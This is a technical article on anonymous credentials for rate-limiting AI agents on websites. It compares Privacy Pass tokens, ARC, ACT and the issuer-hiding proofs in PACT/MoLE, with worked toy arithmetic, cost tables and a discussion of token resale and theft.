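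Free accounts are weaker. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate, from its annual report for 2023, that about 10% of its monthly users were duplicate accounts and about 4% were false.

Company registration fits the arrangement in which the vendor is the issuer's client. It gives the issuer a legal entity to hold responsible, but it doesn't show how many agents the company runs or how well it checks its users. The EU's rules for digital identity wallets define identity data for companies as well as for people, so a company may eventually be able to prove its registration online much as a person proves their identity.

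A deposit would shift the cost onto abusers, because honest clients would get their money back. But with plain blind-signed tokens, nobody knows whose deposit to keep. None of the schemes described so far relies on deposits.

The remaining task is to prove that a person is behind the agent. In 2024 Adler and colleagues described "personhood credentials", which each issuer gives to an eligible person at most once. Porcelli classes this as a concept that nobody has yet deployed. World, a private company's project, does have users. It scans people's irises and by its own count has verified about 18 million people.

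The Clear Human Web, a proposal by the independent researcher Porcelli, starts instead from identity documents that governments already issue. EU member states must offer their residents digital wallets by December 2026, and each wallet will hold a set of personal identification data unique to its owner within that country. Once per period, the user's browser asks an issuer for new tokens. The issuer has the wallet prove that it holds valid identity data, without asking for a name or any other detail, and then signs a fixed number of tokens blind. The browser spends one token to open a session at a site. The site learns which issuer signed the token, which reveals the user's country if each country has its own issuer.

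The AI vendor doesn't appear in this scheme. A program can use its owner's tokens, and the site can't tell the program from the owner. The program's page limit per period is the number of tokens times the page rate times the session length. With 20 tokens, 30 pages a minute and one-hour sessions, one person's agent could fetch 36,000 pages from the boot shop in each period. This limit would stop someone from flooding the shop with a million separate visitors, but it would still allow plenty of copying from the catalogue.

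Porcelli acknowledges a more serious gap. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates for it, but the current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and make another. Someone who wants another 20 tokens can present the wallet again under a new one. The EU's technical papers still require a limit on pseudonyms, but the current design doesn't support it. Until it does, the Clear Human Web can show that a person is behind a client, but not that it is a different person each time. It also leaves out anyone without an EU wallet.

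### Renting, reselling and stealing

Even if a system perfectly limited each person to one credential, people could still sell theirs. Porcelli gives the example of Idena, a project that verified humans by having them all take a test at the same time. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that it had split into hidden pools, most of them run by "puppeteers" who paid people for the use of their keys, if they paid at all. In May 2022, 23 entities held roughly 40% or more of all accounts. The tests may well have worked, in the sense that a real person sat each one, but a few buyers still ended up with many of the accounts.

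The buyer can now be an AI agent. Mehta (2026) studied a marketplace where agents post paid tasks for people, with about a third of the tasks posted through automated channels. The tasks included credential fraud and getting around authentication, at a median price of $25. If someone rented out the 20 tokens in the example above for $25, the buyer would pay about 70 cents per thousand pages.

Tokens can also be stolen rather than sold. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes practical ways to steal the anonymous access tokens that Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI service, uses. A plain Privacy Pass token is not tied to the client that collected it, so a site cannot tell a stolen token from a rented one, or from one that a user willingly gave to an assistant.

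The simplest defence is to issue fewer tokens. Porcelli argues that if each person could appear only once per site in each period, renters would have to give up their own visit to sell it. When the site and the issuer are the same company, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing where clients collect tokens with where they spend them. If a thousand households collect tokens and one server spends them all, somebody is probably hoarding them. This works less well for cloud agents, because a vendor's honest customers may all collect and spend their tokens from the same few data centres.

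Cryptographers have proposed stronger measures. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues (2025) designed tokens that reveal their owner if used more than a set number of times in one context. A seller could still rent out the permitted uses, but would have to trust the buyer not to exceed the limit. Kretzler and Li (2026) go further and make lending itself dangerous, because anyone who helps a buyer spend a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. Porcelli notes that neither design is a standard or part of Privacy Pass, and that adding either to his system would require new cryptography in the wallet.

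Making tokens dangerous to lend would also cause problems for agents. A user who lets a cloud assistant spend tokens is lending them to the assistant's vendor, and the cryptography doesn't distinguish that vendor from a scraper who paid $25. The user would have to either trust the vendor with the secret or keep the credential on a device at home and have the assistant request each token from it.

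## Reusable credentials with a built-in limit

Single-use tokens need a separate signature for every request, and they provide no way to limit use at each site or cut off one agent. Two newer designs try to fix this by giving the agent one credential that it can use many times without anyone being able to link the uses. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) cap the number of uses at each site. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a hidden balance that the site lowers at each visit and can take away.

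Neither ARC nor ACT is a standard, and ARC is unlikely to become one. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025, according to the history of the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025), on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before the group finished its own review. The group stopped work on it in July 2026. ACT comes from *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), an individual draft by two Google employees that was due to lapse in August 2026 unless renewed. A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), fits ACT into Privacy Pass. ARC still matters because Cloudflare's plans for agents need both schemes, and ARC makes up for ACT's weaknesses.

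### ARC: a limit at every site

ARC starts from a message authentication code (MAC), a number computed from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the same key can check it. ARC uses an algebraic MAC, which relies on the same kind of arithmetic as VOPRF tokens. This arithmetic lets the agent disguise the MAC and still prove that it is valid.

This example again uses arithmetic mod 23, where exponents start over after 11. The agent has a secret, 7, and the issuer's key is the pair 4 and 3. The issuer picks a random number, 6, and raises it to the power 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which here is the same as the power 3. The result is 9, so the agent's credential is the pair (6, 9). *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies the real protocol, in which the agent sends its secret in masked form so that the issuer never learns it.

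At each visit the agent raises both numbers to the same random power. With a power of 2, (6, 9) becomes (13, 12). The new pair is still valid, because 13³ mod 23 = 12, but the shop has never seen either number.

The shop would need to know the 7 to check the pair directly. Instead, the agent sends masked versions of the 7 and the second number, and the shop applies the secret key to them. If the credential is genuine, everything that depends on the 7 cancels out and only the masks remain. The agent then proves in zero knowledge that it knows the masks. If the credential were forged, something else would be left over and the proof would fail.

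So far, nothing limits how often the agent can do this. The limit comes from a tag that the agent sends with each use:

tag = T^(1/(m + i))

Here m is the agent's secret and i is a counter that starts at 0. T is a number that anyone can compute by hashing a text that the agent and the site agree on, such as the name of the shop and the current hour. The exponent 1/(m + i) is the one that undoes m + i, just as 9 undid 5 in the VOPRF example. With the secret 7 and a limit of three uses, the tags at two sites might be:

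| | Counter 0 | Counter 1 | Counter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot shop (T = 2) | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Newspaper (T = 8) | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The agent proves that the tag matches the secret in its credential and a counter below the limit. The shop keeps a list of the tags it has seen, so each tag works as a nullifier. With a limit of three visits an hour, the counter can be 0, 1 or 2. If the agent tries a fourth visit in the same hour with the counter set to 3, the proof fails. If it reuses an earlier counter, the tag repeats, so the shop refuses the visit and learns that the same agent made both requests.

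The newspaper's tags have nothing in common with the shop's, so the two sites learn nothing by comparing lists. This solves the problem of the twenty shops, since one credential with a limit of 100 lets an agent make up to 100 requests an hour at each of them. The issuer doesn't need to know in advance which shops the agent will visit. Cloudflare calls this late origin-binding, because the agent ties the credential to a site only when using it there.

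An agent can also use ARC in parallel. Each use needs only the credential and a fresh counter, so the agent can request thirty boot pages at once.

The counter has to stay hidden because a shop that saw it would know that two visits with counter 57 came from different agents, and could guess that a visit with counter 58 came from one of them. The February 2026 version of ARC therefore includes a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within certain bounds. The proof uses commitments, which are numbers that each fix a value without revealing it. Anyone can combine two commitments to get a commitment to the sum of their values.

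The agent writes the counter in binary and commits to each digit. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1 by proving that the digit equals its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1. The shop combines the commitments using the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and checks that the result matches the committed counter. For a limit of 100, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 36, which add up to 99, so the agent can't express a counter of 100 or more.

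### ACT: a balance the site never sees

ACT uses a balance instead of a counter. The credential is a MAC over the balance, a random nullifier, a masking number and a public context, such as the name of the service and the month. The same party issues and accepts the credential, so here the boot shop does both.

Suppose the agent has a balance of 12 and requesting a page deducts 3. To keep the numbers small, let balances have four binary digits, so they run from 0 to 15.

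1. The agent works out what will remain: 12 − 3 = 9, which is 1001 in binary. It makes up a new nullifier for its next credential, commits to the four digits, and hides the new nullifier inside one of the commitments.
2. It sends the shop the old nullifier, the amount 3, the context, the commitments and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the agent holds a valid MAC from this shop with that nullifier and context, that each committed digit is 0 or 1, and that the digits spell the old balance minus 3.
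3. The shop checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its list of spent ones. If it isn't there, the shop adds it.
4. The shop combines the four commitments, counting the digits as 8, 4, 2 and 1. This gives it a commitment to the number 9 and the new nullifier, although it can't see either. It computes a MAC on the commitment and returns it.
5. The agent checks that the shop used its proper key, and now has a new credential with a balance of 9.

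The digits prove that the agent had at least the 3 credits needed for the page. If it had only 2, subtracting 3 would leave −1. The arithmetic has no negative numbers and wraps around at a 76-digit number, so −1 becomes an enormous number that doesn't fit in four binary digits.

The shop has seen a nullifier, the amount, the context, and proof that the balance was at least 3, but not the old balance of 12 or the new balance of 9. On its next visit, the agent shows the new nullifier, which the shop has never seen. As with blind signatures, the shop couldn't link the two visits from the messages alone, even with unlimited computing power, according to Schlesinger and Katz.

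The shop can also return part of the payment. If it charged 3 for a search that turned out to be easy, it can return 2, and the new balance is 11. A site can use this to reserve a large amount before it knows what a request will cost.

A dishonest shop could track agents indefinitely by giving each one a different context, because every replacement credential inherits the context of the last. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require all clients in the same period or service to share one context if the credentials are to be unlinkable. The agent would have to check this itself. The shop can also see the amounts, the times and the agent's internet address, any of which might help it connect visits.

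ACT's main practical weakness is that the agent can't make its next request until the replacement arrives. If each exchange takes 100 milliseconds, thirty boot pages take at least three seconds, whereas with ARC the agent could ask for them all at once. A dropped connection is worse, because if the shop has recorded the old nullifier but the agent never gets the replacement, the agent loses its whole balance. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require the shop to keep each replacement for a while so that the agent can ask for it again.

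An agent can also spend zero credits to get a new credential with the same balance. Schlesinger and Katz suggest this for passing a credential to someone else, since the original holder's copy stops working as soon as the recipient makes the exchange. It would suit people who sell access just as well, because the seller can't spend the balance after the buyer makes the exchange.

### Withholding the replacement

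When the boot thief's agent tries to order forty pairs, a shop that uses ACT can refuse the order and return no replacement credential. The thief has already spent the old credential, so any remaining balance is lost. The shop has cut off one agent without learning whose it is or affecting anyone else.

The shop can't do this with ARC because it has nothing to withhold, since the agent has everything it needs for all its uses once the issuer responds. The shop can refuse the request with tag 3, but it can't tell that the next request, with tag 13, comes from the same agent. As Cloudflare points out, a malicious user can always make the full number of requests at every site.

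ACT requires the shop to decide while the agent is waiting. If the owner of the stolen card complains three weeks later, the shop can't tell which credential now in use descends from the one that bought the boots. To act on late evidence, the shop would need something more, such as a blocklist or a way to trace the agent.

Cloudflare thinks agents will need features of both schemes, and proposed two ways to combine them in October 2025.

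The simpler one adds a single-use token to ARC. Each time the agent uses its ARC credential, it must also hand over a token, and the site gives it another if satisfied. ARC still enforces the limit at each site, but the agent has only one token at a time, so it can't visit two sites in parallel. Any site can also cut the agent off everywhere by not returning a token. If a newspaper withholds the token because the agent ignored its robots.txt file (a site's published instructions for bots), the agent can no longer buy boots, even from a shop that had no complaint. The site also has to judge the agent on a single request, although many attacks show up only as a pattern over many requests.

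In Cloudflare's other proposal, the agent gets an ARC credential that works once at each site. When it first visits the boot shop, it shows this credential, and the shop gives it an ACT credential with a starting balance to use from then on. Suppose the balance is 100 credits, an ordinary page uses 1 and a failed login uses 20. An honest agent could look at 100 pages, but someone trying out stolen passwords would run out after five failed logins. The shop can still withhold the replacement if it is sure it is under attack.

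This arrangement fixes most of the problems with the simpler one. The agent has a separate balance at each site, so it can visit several at once, and if a newspaper cuts it off, it can still use the boot shop. It can't get another starting balance from the shop, because its ARC tag would repeat. It still has to make its requests to each site one at a time, and a ban lasts only as long as the tag does. If the shop puts the date into the text behind T, the thief gets a new tag and a new balance the next day. Otherwise, the ban lasts until the thief obtains another ARC credential.

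Cloudflare has built a small demonstration of the ACT half. A server gives an agent a voucher with three credits, and the agent spends one each time it fetches a pizzeria's menu. The demonstration uses an earlier version of the ACT draft, and Cloudflare said it was still vetting the whole approach for real use. Now that the working group has dropped ARC, the approach would need a replacement for the credential that first admits an agent. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) uses an endorsement for that step, with ACT as one of three options for what follows.

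### What a thousand uses cost

Cloudflare also measured how much work the four schemes take, using its own software for each. In the table below, the figures for 1,000 uses are sums of those measurements and include issuing. The VOPRF column is for an agent that collects its 1,000 tokens in one batch.

| | Blind RSA | VOPRF | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue | 2.69 ms per token | 0.099 ms per token | 1.35 ms, once | 0.25 ms, once |
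| Server time per use | 0.037 ms | 0.057 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.785 ms |
| Data to issue | 512 bytes per token | 64 bytes per token | 672 bytes, once | 317 bytes, once |
| Data per use | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 2,008 bytes |
| **Server time, 1,000 uses** | **2,727 ms** | **156 ms** | **741 ms** | **1,785 ms** |
| **Data, 1,000 uses** | **812 kB** | **160 kB** | **289 kB** | **2,008 kB** |

Issuing one ARC credential for a thousand uses is about 70 times faster than issuing a thousand VOPRF tokens, as Cloudflare says. But by the time the agent has used the credential a thousand times, the server has done almost five times as much work with ARC as with VOPRF tokens, and more than eleven times as much with ACT. This is because the server has to check a zero-knowledge proof at every use, which takes longer than checking a token.

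Cloudflare acknowledges this, and says that issuing and checking tokens currently takes a server less computation than checking a credential. Its measurements support that for VOPRF but not for blind RSA, which is slow to issue. Both reusable schemes, ARC and ACT, take less total server time than blind RSA, but the site does nearly all the work instead of the issuer. Checking an ARC credential takes a site 20 times as long as checking a blind RSA token, and checking an ACT credential takes 48 times as long.

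These times are still small. A shop that received a million requests an hour would need about half an hour of one processor's time to check them all with ACT.

Reusable credentials save work when agents leave most of their allowance unused. If the issuer signs 1,000 VOPRF tokens for an agent that makes ten requests, it has wasted 990 of them. By Cloudflare's figures, ARC takes less server time than a batch of 1,000 VOPRF tokens if the agent makes no more than 142 requests, and ACT takes less if it makes no more than 57. An agent could avoid some of the waste by collecting tokens in smaller batches.

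ACT compares less well on data use. Cloudflare had complained that issuing a thousand blind RSA tokens takes 500 kilobytes, but using ACT a thousand times takes 2 megabytes, mostly because each range proof is so large.

ARC did better in this test partly because the version Cloudflare measured had no range proof. Yun and colleagues' formula for the later version, which includes one, gives 1,647 bytes per use with a limit of 1,000, nearly six times the 288 bytes Cloudflare measured. The corresponding formula for ACT gives 1,728 bytes for the agent's message. ARC had therefore lost most of its size advantage before the working group dropped it, and the extra proof must also take the server some time to check.

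Reusable credentials offer limits for each site and, with ACT, a way to withdraw access, but they aren't generally more efficient than single-use tokens. Cloudflare similarly says that the reason to use them at present is that they can do things single-use tokens can't, more than any gain in efficiency.

### Why the working group dropped ARC

Both schemes assume that nobody can work backwards from the result of an exponentiation to the exponent. A large quantum computer could do this, and could then compute an issuer's secret key and forge credentials. Forgery of this kind isn't possible until such a machine exists, but the threat to privacy starts earlier, because a shop can store records of today's visits and try to link them in twenty years.

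ARC's tags would make this easy. Someone who could recover exponents would find that the boot shop's tags, 3, 13 and 9, come from the numbers 7, 8 and 9. Real secrets are so large that two agents would almost never have neighbouring ones, so three consecutive numbers almost certainly belong to one agent. The newspaper's tags come from the same three numbers, which would link the agent's visits to both sites.

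Yun and colleagues discuss another quantum attack, on how credentials are issued. A malicious issuer with a quantum computer could find two secret keys that match the same public key, use one for some agents and the other for the rest, and later tell the two groups apart. They don't consider this an immediate concern, because the issuer would need the quantum computer when it issued the credentials. They mention a possible fix but say it needs more analysis.

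The working group had known about the problem since at least July 2025, when notes from an IETF meeting listed post-quantum suitability as something to solve. The agenda for an interim meeting of the group (IETF, 2026) included a post-quantum update on ARC. On 22 July 2026 Benjamin Schwartz wrote in the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) that the group had been "unable to develop an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability". The group decided to concentrate on alternatives that could offer this property. Schwartz gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether the versions the group considered were too large, too slow or too complicated.

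ACT may be one replacement, though Schwartz's note doesn't name it or any other. Schlesinger and Katz say that a quantum computer could break ACT's security but not its users' privacy. A thief could forge credits, forcing the shop to switch to another scheme, but the shop still couldn't link the visits it had recorded.

### Why the key gives the issuer away

Suppose Alder, the vendor that charges €20 a month, issues its users ARC credentials that the boot shop wants to accept. As with VOPRF tokens, Alder must either trust the shop with its secret key or check every credential itself.

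In either case the shop learns that the agent comes from Alder, because the credential passes only with Alder's key. With any other key, the terms in the check don't cancel. If Birch and Cedar also gave the shop their keys, it could try all three and see which one worked.

The vendors could share Guild's key instead, as they could with tokens. But Guild would then face the same choice with every site that accepts the credentials. That is much harder for an issuer that serves unrelated sites than for a company like Cloudflare.

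ACT avoids the problem if the shop issues the credentials itself, because each credential then reveals only the shop as its issuer. But the shop still needs a reason to give an unknown agent its starting balance. If the agent qualifies by showing a credential that only Alder could have issued, the shop learns the vendor's name then, and hiding it afterwards is of little use.

BBS signatures, which ACT adapts, would remove the need to share a secret key, because anyone can check them with a public one. The trick is a function called a pairing. In ACT, the MAC is a number A that satisfies

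A^(e + x) = B

where x is the secret key, e is a random number that the issuer picks for each credential, and B encodes the balance and the other contents. The shop can check this because it knows x. Someone who knows only the public key, G^x, can't raise A to the power x. But a pairing takes two numbers and, in effect, multiplies their hidden exponents. Anyone can compute G^(e + x) from the public key, pair it with A, and compare the result with the pairing of B and G. The two match only if the equation above holds. (The agent would do this inside a zero-knowledge proof, so that the site never saw A itself.)

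Yun and colleagues decided against BBS because software and hardware support pairings less widely than ordinary elliptic curves. Cloudflare says that publicly verifiable versions of ARC and ACT are possible "at an additional cost" but gives no timings, so it is hard to say how much slower they would be.

Yun and colleagues also considered versions of BBS that need no pairings because only the key holder checks the credentials, but concluded that these need more analysis and review before they can be deployed safely. ACT is a scheme of this kind. The ACT paper cites a 2023 analysis of BBS for the assumption its security depends on, but ARC's designers, writing the same month, evidently didn't think the general approach was ready.

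Alder's public key would still identify Alder, as it does with blind RSA tokens. But the shop can now hold all three vendors' public keys without being able to forge anything, and the agent can use them to prove that one of the three signed its credential.

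## Hiding which party vouched

If Alder vouches for its own users' agents with ordinary tokens, its key tells the shop whose agents they are.

People have a similar problem when websites vouch for them. Bosk, Frey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Issuer Anonymous Credential* that anonymous credential schemes usually disclose the issuer. Mozilla adds in its post on PACT that a site could learn from the issuer's name where its visitor has been, and that the set of issuers a visitor can use works as a fingerprint. With 20 possible issuers, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or about a million.

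The way out is an issuer-hiding proof, which shows only that one of the keys on the shop's list signed the agent's credential.

### A proof for two issuers

According to *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025), several schemes hide the issuer by raising its public key to a random power and then proving that the result comes from a key on the list.

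Suppose Alder's public key is 8 and Birch's is 18, again working mod 23, where exponents start over after 11. The agent has a signature from Alder. It picks the exponent 7 and disguises Alder's key as 8⁷ mod 23 = 12. With a suitable signature scheme, the agent can also adjust the signature so that it verifies under 12.

The shop can check the signature against 12, but anybody can invent a key and sign with it. So the agent must prove that it knows a power that turns either 8 or 18 into 12. A forger who had invented the key 12 would know its secret half. If the forger also knew the power, 7, dividing the secret half by 7 would give Alder's secret key, which nobody outside Alder should be able to find.

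The tool for this is a Schnorr proof, named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. With only Alder's key on the list, it would go like this:

1. The agent picks a random number, 5, and sends 8⁵ mod 23 = 16.
2. The shop sends a random challenge, 6.
3. The agent answers with 5 + 6 × 7 = 47, which leaves 3 when divided by 11.
4. The shop checks that 8³ and 16 × 12⁶ are equal. Both are 6 mod 23.

The answer doesn't reveal the 7, because the random 5 masks it. Someone who doesn't know the 7 can prepare a correct answer to at most one challenge, since correct answers to two different challenges would be enough to calculate the 7. They therefore have a 1 in 11 chance of passing with these toy numbers and practically none with real ones.

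But a bluffer who knows the challenge in advance can always cheat. They pick the answer first and work backwards to an opening number that fits. This looks like a flaw, but it's what makes a proof for two issuers possible. The agent gives a real proof for Alder's key and a fake one for Birch's:

1. For Birch's key, the agent picks its own challenge, 4, and an answer, 2. It works backwards to the opening number, 18² ÷ 12⁴ mod 23 = 9.
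2. For Alder's key, it picks 5 and gets the opening number 16, as before.
3. It sends both opening numbers, and the shop replies with one challenge, 10.
4. The agent must split the 10 into two challenges that add up to it. It has already used 4 for Birch, so Alder's has to be 6. It answers that one honestly, with 3.

| | Alder's key, 8 | Birch's key, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening number | 16 | 9 |
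| Challenge | 6 | 4 |
| Answer | 3 | 2 |
| The shop checks (mod 23) | 8³ = 16 × 12⁶ | 18² = 9 × 12⁴ |

The shop sees two columns that both pass, with challenges that add up to 10. It can't tell whether the agent chose the 4 and was left with the 6, or the other way round. The agent could choose only one of the challenges freely, so at least one column must be real. With a longer list, the agent fakes every column except one.

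A quantum computer wouldn't help the shop, because 12 is also 18⁹. Each key on the list gives 12 when raised to some power, so finding the powers doesn't show which key the agent used. ARC's tags lacked this property.

In practice the agent computes the 10 itself instead of waiting for the shop to send it. It hashes its opening numbers together with the shop's original request for a proof, which saves an exchange and stops anyone from reusing the proof elsewhere.

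### From PACT to MoLE

PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) is a proposal to use such proofs across the web. Mozilla sketched it with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others at a workshop of the web standards body W3C in May 2026. Schlesinger, of Google, writes in a message about the workshop that the participants combined several technical proposals into one architecture. They counted browser-based AI agents as user agents, the same category as browsers, so the design is meant to cover them too.

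MoLE is the protocol side of PACT. Three drafts from July 2026, by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, cover its architecture, its protocols and how to carry them over HTTP. The W3C would define a browser interface. Nobody has deployed MoLE, and the IETF has set up a mailing list for it but not yet a working group.

In MoLE's terms, Alder is an anchor, which knows the client and vouches for it. The boot shop is its own moderator, the party that sets the limits. A visit goes as follows:

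1. Alder gives the agent an endorsement. The agent makes up a nullifier and Alder signs it blind, so Alder knows which account asked but wouldn't recognise the endorsement later.
2. The agent opens the boots page, and the shop asks for a credential. The agent doesn't have one from this shop, so it redeems the endorsement. The shop learns the nullifier, the period in which the endorsement is valid, and that one of its accepted anchors signed it. If the nullifier is new, the shop issues a credential with a starting balance.
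3. The agent presents the credential. The shop asks a yes-or-no question about its hidden contents, such as whether the balance is at least 3, and learns only the answer.
4. The shop sends the page along with an updated credential, which may be worth more or less than the old one.

From the messages alone, the shop can't link the presentation to the redemption or to later presentations. *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) specifies that the shop can cut the agent off at step 4 by marking the update as absent. A shop can also make the scheme optional by serving the page to everyone and offering a higher limit to visitors with a credential. In that case, Schlesinger and colleagues want clients to occasionally ignore the offer at random, so that sites keep working for visitors who have no credential.

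An agent without any endorsement may still get access. Mozilla suggests a shop could start its credential after a CAPTCHA or a login, much as sites do today.

The credential can take three forms. ACT, with its hidden balance, is the only one that Schlesinger and colleagues say has all the required properties. The simplest alternative is a single Privacy Pass token that the shop replaces after each use, which shows only whether the agent is still welcome. The other represents a balance with tokens worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, like coins, so a balance of 12 would be an 8 and a 4. The agent may need change, and the shop might recognise it by the number of tokens it requests. Neither alternative guarantees that an update applies to the credential the agent has just shown.

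### Two ways to prove an endorsement

MoLE has two protocols for hiding the anchor. One requires the anchor to use new cryptography, and the other works with digital documents people may already have.

The new one, provisionally called the issuer-hiding anonymous token (IHAT), uses the 1-of-n proof described above on P-256, a widely supported elliptic curve, and doesn't need pairings. The agent exchanges two rounds of messages with the anchor to get an endorsement. The anchor has to store the first round until the second arrives, and Schlesinger and colleagues haven't decided how it should match the two.

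More seriously, the document that would define IHAT's cryptography isn't finished. IHAT's steps have names, such as "Prepare" and "Prove", but nobody can build it from the July drafts. A likely source for the missing part is *Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials from Key-Randomizable Signatures* (Flamini, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026), which constructs tokens that hide their issuer and gives MoLE as a use for them. Cryptographers at Google and Akamai helped write it.

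Longfellow is an open-source zero-knowledge proof system from Google. It works on documents such as mdocs, the format used for mobile driving licences. The issuer signs the document in the ordinary way and doesn't have to know about MoLE. The client then proves that it holds a validly signed document from an accepted issuer, without revealing the issuer or the document's contents.

Proving a statement about an ordinary signature takes much more work than proving one about a signature designed for such proofs. *Longfellow*, a technical summary of the system, reports about 1.2 seconds to prove a full mdoc on a phone, 0.68 seconds to check it on a Pixel 6 Pro, and a proof of about 300 kilobytes. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Frigo (2025), who helped design Longfellow, reports an experiment in which hiding the issuer's signing key among 1,000 keys added negligible time and size.

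Frigo also gives a reason to hide the issuer even when users don't mind revealing their vendor. A malicious issuer with several keys could mark a particular user by using a particular key for them, and a colluding site would recognise the mark unless the proof hid the key.

IHAT has no published sizes, but a plain 1-of-n proof needs a 32-byte challenge and a 32-byte answer for each anchor. That is 320 bytes for five anchors, 6.4 kilobytes for 100 and 64 kilobytes for 1,000. The proof would be as big as Longfellow's at about 4,700 anchors.

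| | IHAT | Longfellow |
|---|---|---|
| What the anchor does | Runs a new signing protocol | Nothing new |
| Size of the proof | About 64 bytes per anchor (estimate) | About 300 kB |
| Time to prove and check | No figures; grows with the list | About 1.2 s and 0.7 s on phones |
| Nullifiers per client | One per endorsement | One per document in each period |
| State of the work | Cryptography not yet written | Working software; experimental circuit for hiding the issuer |

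The size matters because the agent redeems its endorsement in an HTTP header, which is meant for short pieces of text. A Longfellow proof would take up about 400 kilobytes once encoded as text. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that large headers are hard to deploy and have not yet settled on an alternative. Even IHAT with 100 anchors would need about 8.5 kilobytes for the proof, and the shop would have to send another 4.4 kilobytes of keys.

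The time matters less, because an agent redeems an endorsement only when it needs a new credential. If 10,000 newcomers an hour came to the shop, checking their Longfellow proofs would keep two processors as fast as the phone's busy. An attacker could add to this load by sending junk proofs, so Schlesinger and colleagues suggest making clients solve a computational puzzle first.

Longfellow has had more scrutiny than IHAT could have had. Google describes a flaw, fixed in version 0.8.4, that let a dishonest prover substitute its own values for fields in an mdoc. Google also reports that four academics analysed the protocol and proved two security theorems about it. The proofs are reassuring about the design, but they don't cover the code that checks documents, which is where the flaw was.

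Cloud agents also face a practical problem. Frigo (2025) explains in another message that Longfellow's mdoc proof checks two signatures, one by the issuer on the document and one by the phone's secure hardware on the current session. If MoLE keeps the second check, an assistant in a data centre can't redeem its user's driving licence unless the user's phone takes part.

### One endorsement, several shops

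What happens if the agent wants to visit twenty shops, each of which is its own moderator?

With IHAT, Alder would have to give each user twenty endorsements per period, because two shops that saw the same nullifier could link the visits. An abuser could then take all twenty to the boot shop and collect twenty starting balances, which is the same problem that single-use tokens had with per-shop limits.

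Longfellow has the opposite problem. Its nullifier depends on a secret in the document and on the period, so each document produces only one per period. Porcelli notes that the nullifier doesn't depend on the site. If two shops use the same periods, an agent that visits both in the same period gives both the same nullifier. To stay unlinkable, it could use its document at only one of them per period. And if the issuer doesn't limit how many documents a person can get, that person can collect any number of nullifiers.

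Adding the shop's name to Longfellow's calculation would help with both problems, as it did in ARC. The drafts don't propose this.

Mozilla also suggests getting around the problem by having many sites share a moderator. The agent then redeems one endorsement for a credential that works at all of them. Good behavior at the newspaper gets it more access at the boot shop, but if the newspaper cuts it off, it loses access to the boot shop too. The shared moderator also gains a lot of power over who can browse.

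### Keeping the proof small

Mozilla imagines that any website that can observe its users could become an anchor, so a moderator's list might be long. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that grow more slowly than the list, mostly for use in digital identity wallets. Much of this work uses BBS signatures.

In one approach, the shop signs each issuer's key on its list. The agent then proves that it holds a credential from an issuer whose key the shop has signed. The proof doesn't include the other keys, so its size doesn't depend on how many issuers are listed. *Differential Trust* (2026) describes how to hide the issuer's key. The agent disguises the key and the shop's signature on it with the same random number, so the shop can check that the signature matches the key without recognising either.

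*Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials* (Katz and Sefranek, 2025) presents a scheme that hides the issuer of a BBS credential permanently, whatever computers an observer may have later. However, the shop needs its own secret key to check a credential, which it has to manage and could lose, according to *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys* (Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann, 2026). The scheme in that later paper keeps the proof at a constant size and lets anyone check it.

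The 1-of-n proof can also be made smaller. Flamini and colleagues study more advanced versions in their paper on tokens. Some proofs of this type grow with the logarithm of the number of issuers, so going from 100 issuers to 1,000 adds about three steps instead of 900 columns.

Other schemes change who does the signing. Garg, Garg and colleagues (2025) let several issuers vouch jointly while keeping the proof a constant size. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) hide the issuer both when the token is issued and when the client spends it. Hiding the issuer during issuance seems of little use to Alder, whose users have to log in to Alder anyway.

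These are research papers, and most are preprints. A shop that accepts five AI vendors doesn't need any of their techniques, because 320 bytes is already small. The techniques would start to matter if MoLE attracted hundreds of anchors.

### Every newcomer gets the same start

Much of the burden of hiding the anchor falls on honest users, because every newcomer has to start at the level that suits the weakest anchor. Alder's paying customers can't ask for a bigger starting balance, since the request would reveal Alder as their anchor.

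That level depends on the X × E bound, where X is the number of requests the shop allows per credential and E is the number of endorsements an attacker can get.

Suppose the shop can put up with 10,000 unwanted requests a month from an attacker who has €1,000 to spend. At €20 per account, the attacker can buy 50 Alder accounts. If each comes with one endorsement, the shop can set X at 200. Now the shop adds Cedar to its list, and Cedar accounts cost ten cents each in bulk. The attacker can buy 10,000 of them, so the shop has to lower X to 1.

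So after the shop adds Cedar, someone who pays Alder €20 a month gets one page before the shop must decide whether to trust them further. If Alder gave its users twenty endorsements so that they could visit twenty shops, the shop would already have had to lower X from 200 to 10 with only Alder on the list.

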